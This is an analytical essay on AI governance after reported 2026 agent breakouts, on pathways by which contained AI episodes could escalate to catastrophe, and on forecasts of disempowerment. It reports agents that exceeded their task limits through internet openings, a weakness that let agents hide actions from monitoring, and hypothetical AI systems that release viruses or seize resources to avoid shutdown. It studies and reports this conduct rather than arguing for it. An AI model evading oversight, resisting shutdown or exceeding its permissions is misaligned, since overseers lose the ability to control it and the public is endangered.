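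*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and its rivals copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field, which fits Carlsmith's worry about competition. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, replies that the strategy is a bad deal if the "top" is "still woefully inadequate". Amodei himself doesn't think voluntary action is enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

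### What governments required

In the summer, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked for government support for an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers can build AI systems above a given level of capability. The letter asked for the tools to do this, a more modest request than an immediate pause.

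On 29 September, six large technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was then considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

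By early December, the accord had deadlines but few results that anyone could check. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
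| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so they are relevant to what went wrong in the summer. But companies have only promised to meet the deadlines, and missing one would not break the law.

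The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a hotline for reporting incidents. This could help in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, where players didn't know whether to blame China or a rogue AI system. But a hotline doesn't limit what either country may build, and Amodei argues against stopping partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

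Binding law has moved more slowly. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at the end of November, US states were still leading on regulation while politicians in Washington argued over whether federal law should override state rules. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states go further in most areas. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. More responses are therefore ready for the next warning than in July, and some come from companies the rules would restrict.

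### Whether anyone removed the cause

The July breach had at least two kinds of cause. The agents had openings to the internet, and they were willing to use them even when they knew this went beyond their task.

AI companies have fixed many security weaknesses. OpenAI now bars internet access during its most advanced training, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. OpenAI is also reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not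 verified this.

There is much less evidence that the agents have become less willing to exceed their limits. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which likely contributed to the problem. This investigation was more serious than what Yudkowsky and Soares described in 2025, but nobody has shown what changed inside the models, so the explanation is still far less specific than the worn wire in the Apollo case. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that the tendency was still there in September. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and plans to move more than 100 others, but it's too early to know whether this will help.

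OpenAI could test whether training has changed its models' behaviour by giving a new model the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the old test environment, with the old openings restored. If the model ignored the openings, even with no sign that anyone was watching, that would be good evidence of a change. If it broke out as often as before, the company would still be relying on its new barriers, which would have to hold against more capable models each year.

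## Causal analyses: how a contained episode could still lead to catastrophe

If those barriers failed, people might still contain the AI system that got out. The outcome would then be bounded, but it could be one of the worst disasters in history. A defeated AI system could leave behind a virus that is still spreading, a war between two countries, or a government that has used the emergency to make itself impossible to remove.

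A global catastrophe here means mass death or the collapse of essential systems, such as food and electricity, across much of the world. Sotala sets the threshold at ten million deaths, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets it at 100 million deaths or something comparably bad.

An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophe becomes existential if it kills everyone, if the survivors can never rebuild, or if they are permanently stuck in a much worse society. A dictatorship that never ended could therefore be existential even if it killed far fewer people than a war that killed a billion but from which humanity recovered.

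### Damage done before containment

Suppose an AI system releases an engineered virus to weaken the people who are trying to shut it down. They shut it down three days later, but the virus keeps spreading, and farms, hospitals and power stations run short of staff. This becomes an existential catastrophe only if the system is able to make such a virus, has a reason to use it, and releases it before people stop it, and if the survivors then fail to recover.

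Karnofsky thinks a bioweapon would usually be a poor way to take over, but Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by Redwood Research, gives a reason to worry about one anyway. A very powerful AI system might be able to take over without killing many people, but a weaker one might need mass deaths to have a good chance of success. Weaker systems are also more likely to fail, so some of the deadliest attempts could be unsuccessful. Greenblatt adds that having many rogue systems makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic. But a system that needed human allies might have a reason to kill fewer people.

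Greenblatt guesses that a successful AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. We can't apply these figures to failed attempts, because much of the expected death toll comes from what AI systems might do after taking over, such as expanding industry until the oceans boil. If that didn't cause extinction, he guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. This second estimate also assumes that the takeover succeeds. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

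*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically don't spell out the physical steps to catastrophe. It also describes Stuxnet, a hostile program that reportedly ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. That damage falls far short of mass death, though a biological virus could do far more. But the weakest step in the causal chain is still the one from mass death to permanent loss. Remote communities and well-stocked shelters do little to prevent disempowerment, but they would help a great deal at this step because some of the people in them would probably survive.

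### An attack blamed on the wrong country

Suppose AI agents black out several American cities, and the US government wrongly concludes that China did it. The United States retaliates before it learns the truth, China strikes back, and the conflict grows into a nuclear war from which the survivors never recover.

The initial mistake is plausible. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to treat the attack as an act of war if they suspected China. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls rogue AI a blind spot in security doctrine because defence planners traditionally look for human attackers. Carlsmith notes that an AI system may also lack the "return address" that mutually assured destruction depends on. A government under pressure to retaliate quickly could find it much easier to target a country.

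AI could make a crisis harder to manage once it has begun. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and colleagues, warns that military AI could give leaders less time to decide, and that third parties could use AI to deceive both sides. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

The link between retaliation and all-out war is much weaker. Both governments would know that a nuclear war could destroy them, and the Chinese government would know that it hadn't launched the attack. It could offer evidence of this, although a guilty government would also deny responsibility. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers within days of the disclosure. A similar admission could prevent a war, but only if the developer knew what its agents had done and the other side believed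 the admission.

Even if a government correctly identifies its attacker, its response could still start a wider war. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a robotics company destroys foreign spy drones and launches a counterattack abroad. When its government sends in the police, the company's executives secretly launch a cyberattack on that government, partly to make it more willing to fight the foreign country. The government correctly traces the attack and responds with military force. This outrages robotics companies around the world, and many end up fighting their own governments. The scenario is hard to imagine today because it requires companies that can fight a state, and people make the worst decisions in it.

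### Disruption that other AI systems exploit

Carlsmith worries that some misaligned systems would behave well until others had caused enough disorder to make a bid for power worthwhile. In the earlier example, a system that valued a takeover at ten times its present position would attempt one if its chance of success was above 9%, or above 3% if its position was insecure. A blackout caused by another system might raise that chance from 5% to 10%. A crackdown on all AI systems after the blackout could be just as dangerous, because it would make their positions less secure.

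Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how this could happen across a whole economy. Training might produce many AI systems that seek influence, because being useful and seeming harmless is a good way to gain influence. Now and then one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take the money and disappear, or a law-enforcement system might seize resources to avoid being shut down. People would fix these problems while they were small, and if they fixed them well, they might never see a medium-sized failure that warned them of a larger one.

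Meanwhile, people would hand over so much work to machines that they could no longer recover if many of the machines failed at once. The systems would then have less reason to please people and more reason to secure influence over whatever came after a collapse.

Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A contained AI episode could be that cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail in the unfamiliar conditions, which would worsen the crisis and put other systems in situations unlike anything in their training. Those systems would fail too, and frightened people would also make mistakes. It might be hard to tell which machines were broken and which were deliberately taking power. The main difference from an ordinary disaster is that people would afterwards have to live with powerful AI systems that they probably couldn't remove.

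Stix and colleagues describe a similar "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. They add that an ordinary malfunction could be the trigger, so the danger would remain even if developers solved the problem of misaligned goals.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that a large share of systems would fail or turn on people in the same crisis. If only a few do, people can use the others to recover. Dung and Mai similarly argue that combining several AI safety techniques helps less if they tend to fail together. People could also keep the ability to run essential services by hand. Christiano thinks a large effort to rely less on fragile machines might work but could be very expensive.

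### Emergency measures that outlast the emergency

A government frightened by an AI attack might take control of all advanced AI development, give the police new powers, or rush to build military AI. It might keep these measures even after people contain the rogue system. A small group could then use them to take power permanently, or a race with a rival country could end in war or a later AI takeover.

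*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a US-led AI project plan for an attempted coup by its own members, because very powerful AI could concentrate enormous power in the few people overseeing it. It also recommends planning for threats of attack, including nuclear attack, from a rival that thinks the project is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A government that centralised AI to prevent another episode might therefore make a coup or a war more likely.

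Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would take time and money away from safety research and make countries more secretive. They also argue that governments might still hold back from a preventive war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they may be unable to destroy a rival's AI programme, and because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. A serious AI attack would weaken the first reason, since leaders would find it much harder to dismiss the technology afterwards.

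The least likely step is that the emergency measures last forever. Even the state of emergency that Egypt imposed after President Anwar Sadat's assassination in 1981 ended in 2012. Dictators die, their allies quarrel, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds. AI could remove some of these limits, because a government with automated police and weapons would need far fewer people to obey it.

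### Many small shocks

A series of smaller episodes might also do lasting damage, even if none of them looked like a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one more causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or permanent decline.

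Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets and lead to riots. Disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and errors in AI systems spread to healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

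The accumulative hypothesis doesn't require any AI system to seek power, since criminals, companies and governments do much of the damage by using AI badly. It therefore covers much more than failed takeovers, but it helps explain when a series of contained episodes would be dangerous. Suppose society's resilience starts at 100, each episode reduces it by 10, and people restore 6 before the next one. If society collapses at 50, the eleventh episode will cause the collapse. If people restore all 10 each time, society will never collapse.

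Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a disaster to spread, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. The world economy, for example, was growing again in 2021, the year after Covid-19 spread worldwide.

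### What this adds to Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply an 8.1% chance that misaligned AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage but stops short of disempowering humanity. If 10% of these cases led to lasting catastrophe, that would add about 0.8 percentage points to his overall estimate of 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%.

| Bounded cases that lead to lasting catastrophe | Added risk (percentage points) | New total | Chance needed at each link |
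|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 5.2% | 22% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 5.9% | 40% |
| 50% | 4.1 | 9.2% | 63% |

The last column gives a rough idea of how demanding these assumptions are. The calculation assumes four independent pathways (early damage, mistaken blame, exploitation by other systems and lasting emergency measures), each with four equally likely links. For the overall probability to reach 10%, each pathway needs a probability of about 2.6%, or 40% at every link (0.4⁴). If one link had only a 5% chance, its pathway's probability would fall to about 0.3%. A pathway's probability therefore depends much more on its weakest links than on how plausible its start sounds.

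The addition must also avoid counting the same catastrophe twice. If other misaligned systems exploit the disruption and disempower humanity before 2070, premise 5 already covers that outcome, because it concerns AI power-seeking in aggregate. The extra risk comes from wars, social collapse and human dictatorships, and from AI takeovers after 2070.

But the 8.1% also leaves out smaller episodes that could have terrible consequences, such as an attack that did $1 billion of damage and started a war. Carlsmith says he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises, but he excludes cases where AI gives the wrong people too much power. So his estimate would not cover a permanent dictatorship that began with emergency measures.

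### Why a contained episode could leave people safer

Societies have recovered from enormous losses. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population within a few years. The population took more than a century to recover, but people kept farming and trading, and many governments survived. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people and left much of Germany and Japan in ruins, yet West Germany and Japan were among the world's largest economies by the end of the 1960s.

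These cases are a strong reason to doubt that mass death would usually prevent recovery permanently, though they aren't a perfect guide. Modern cities, unlike medieval villages, can't feed themselves without electricity. After the war, Germany and Japan could trade with countries that were still working, which might be impossible after a worldwide collapse. We also can't learn how often humanity would recover by looking only at disasters it survived.

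Recovery also depends on who holds power afterwards. In the century after Cortés landed, central Mexico may have lost more than four-fifths of its population. The population eventually grew again, but the Aztec state never returned, because Spain ruled the country. People could rebuild after an AI attack if they had removed the system responsible, but they might never regain control if the AI systems that Christiano describes remained.

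A contained episode could also reduce later risk by prompting reform. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe from future AI systems is 20%, and a frightening episode leads to reforms that halve that risk. If the episode itself had a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe, the overall risk would fall to 10.9% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10). If it had a 10% chance, the overall risk would be 19%, only slightly lower than before. Above about 11%, the episode would increase the overall risk.

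Halving later risk would take more than repairing the damage the rogue system did. Carlsmith thinks an adequate response would probably have to make safe systems easier to build, weaken the incentives to use unsafe ones, or reduce the number of people and organisations able to take the risk. Even if these reforms worked, people would have died in the episode that prompted them, and the calculation leaves those deaths out.

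## Forecasts of partial and total loss of control

Nobody can measure how much a frightening episode would reduce later risk, but several organisations have asked panels of forecasters to estimate related probabilities. Some panellists are experts on AI or other dangers, and others are superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions.

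### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. In the tournament's terms, AI would cause a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives these medians:

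| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI-caused extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 25% | 18% |

The experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But the last row shows that the groups roughly agreed about how a catastrophe would end, with both expecting most catastrophes to leave many survivors. They disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide, because the median forecaster may differ between the two questions.

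Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses the problem that forecasters can't collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. For questions about the distant future, the tournament's organisers instead rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This works well if the others are well informed, but it also rewards people for matching the others' mistakes.

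Estimates also depended on how the question was worded. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another.

### Superforecasters on premise 5

The best forecast of whether power-seeking would stop short comes from a separate project in 2023, in which superforecasters from the company Good Judgment reviewed Carlsmith's report. Their combined estimate for premise 5, the chance of disempowerment after trillion-dollar damage, was 5%, compared with his 40%.

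The superforecasters gave probabilities of 80%, 90% and 58% to the first three premises, all higher than Carlsmith's, and 25% to premise 4, the trillion-dollar damage. Multiplying these four figures gives a 10.4% chance of large-scale harm, not far below the 13.5% that Carlsmith's figures imply. That 10.4% consists of 9.9% for bounded harm and 0.5% for disempowerment, a ratio of 19 to 1, while Carlsmith's ratio is 3 to 2. On these figures, the superforecasters and Carlsmith nearly agree about the chance of large-scale harm but disagree about how likely it is to end in disempowerment.

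The superforecasters also put premise 6, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, at 40%. Their six figures multiply to about 0.2%, but their combined estimate that all six premises are true was 1%. The two numbers can differ because the product of the combined estimates for each step need not equal the combined estimate for the whole. Another possible reason is the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people answering a long chain of questions don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. This could easily lower an estimate of premise 5, which requires people to imagine a world where many warnings have already failed.

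Carlsmith moved only slightly towards their view. He didn't find most of their written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how much a good record on short-term questions should count when forecasting events decades away.

### Extinct, collapsed or merely powerless

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up project to find out why such groups disagree. The project, reported by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. At the end, the median probability given to an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group.

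The project counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct, or if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million for at least a million years. An AI system that took permanent control of a rich world with eight billion people would not count. The organisers also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

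Another question, closer to disempowerment, was when, if ever, people would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To meet this condition, AI would have to dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The median sceptic therefore expected humans to lose their dominant position eventually, though not all participants would have considered this bad, and people might choose it.

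The groups were also much closer on a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Someone who thinks power-seeking will stay bounded until 2100 may therefore still expect serious harm from it later.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For one question, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of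 the public.

The experts gave a 2% chance that, by 2050, AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. On their figures, major harm is about 31 times as likely as a catastrophe of that size. This ratio is consistent with the view that most AI disasters would stay bounded, but it doesn't measure how often an AI system's attempt to gain power would stop short of total human disempowerment. The forecasters most often expected major harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into essential infrastructure, and many of these events would involve no such attempt.

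### After July

These forecasters answered about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and the panel's next survey was to be about the benefits of AI. The closest later comparison comes from AI models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecasts of four leading models on 10 September:

| Outcome | Human experts, May–June | AI models, September |
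|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |

The forecasters and the wording changed as well as the date, so the figures in the last column may not reflect the summer's breaches. The models' estimates for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gave the models' figure for 2050 as less than 5%. The figure may have fallen slightly since September, but such a small change could easily be noise.

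AI models now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less ordinary ones. Questions about catastrophes caused by AI are among the least ordinary, and they also require the models to forecast what systems like themselves will do. However, the institute repeats the exercise every week and asks separately about human disempowerment, so it should be much easier to see how the next serious incident affects the models' forecasts.

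Individual estimates from after July don't show a trend either. Harford quotes Hubinger, now at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but said nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

### What a death toll leaves out

Deaths are a poor measure of disempowerment. Suppose that in 2 of 100 equally likely futures, terrorists use AI to kill a billion people and humans stay in charge, while in another 4, AI systems take permanent control and kill hardly anyone. A perfect forecaster would put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, measured by deaths, at 2% and the chance of disempowerment at 4%. The catastrophe forecast would still be 2% if there were no AI takeovers in any of the futures.

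The 2022 figures for extinction have a similar problem. Some forecasters thought extinction unlikely because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down, but remoteness does little to prevent disempowerment.

Some surveys combine the two outcomes instead. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* presents a December 2024 survey that asked researchers how likely extinction or extreme disempowerment was. The median answer was 10%, a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more. The question covers bloodless takeovers but doesn't separate them from extinction.

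"Catastrophic" can also mean very different things. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic results. The institute's experts gave all AI-caused catastrophes by 2050 a combined probability of 2%. Either the MIT panel was far more worried, or it meant a much milder kind of catastrophe.

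### Panels that expected slower progress

Several panels have underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests that the median expert on the current panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

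In the 2026 survey, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. If these were the only two scenarios, the panel's overall forecast of 2% would correspond to a 25% chance of the second, more rapid one. Raising that chance to 75% would raise the forecast to 4%. So if the experts are right about each scenario but underestimate the pace of progress, the overall risk could be twice their forecast, though catastrophe would still be unlikely.

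A more basic objection is that nobody has a tested method for producing these numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that first appeared in 2024, argues that estimates of existential risk make vague intuitions look like measurements. This objection applies much more strongly to disempowerment than to major harm, because people can start checking the major harm forecast in a few years but can never check a forecast of their own extinction. The experts gave a one in four chance that the first major harm event, if there is one by 2050, would come by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance of such an event by then.

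### One episode or ten

A forecast for one episode can also be very different from a forecast for a whole period. If ten major episodes each had an independent 5% chance of growing into disempowerment, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

This assumes that people learn nothing. If each contained episode led to reforms that halved the risk from the next, the chances would be 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, and the total would be only about 10%. Let *ℓ* be the learning rate, the share by which the risk falls from one episode to the next. It can be negative if AI systems improve faster than the defences:

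| Learning rate (*ℓ*) | Risk from the tenth episode | Total over ten episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 28% |
| 0 | 5% | 40% |
| −10% | 11.8% | 57% |

All four rows start with the same 5% risk, so two people could agree on the risk from the next episode and on the number of episodes, but disagree by a factor of nearly six about the total risk.

The number of episodes also matters less the faster people learn. If people halve the risk each time, the total risk over even a hundred episodes would be about 10%, and more than half of that would come from the first. If they learn nothing, a hundred episodes would make disempowerment almost certain.

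This helps explain the gap over premise 5. With ten episodes and no learning, Carlsmith's 40% corresponds to a risk of about 5% per episode. The superforecasters' 5% fits an initial risk of about 2.5% that halves with each episode. Neither side stated a learning rate, and the superforecasters could instead have expected fewer episodes or a much lower risk from each. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the main disagreements between their two groups was over how well society would respond to dangers from AI. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. In the 2026 survey, forecasters disagreed about whether warning events would bring protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity.

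The mixed response to the summer's breaches doesn't settle how quickly people learn from warnings. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* treats the attention the breaches received as evidence against the view that people would ignore warning shots. It still gives only a 30% chance that warnings will lead to a solution in time, because its author thinks developers would probably fail to find and stop a rogue superintelligence.

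Forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related criticism of Carlsmith's argument in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks it encourages people to ask whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe, when they should ask whether it will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. With the 10% learning rate, for example, the total risk is 28% after ten episodes but would eventually rise to about 40% if the episodes never stopped.
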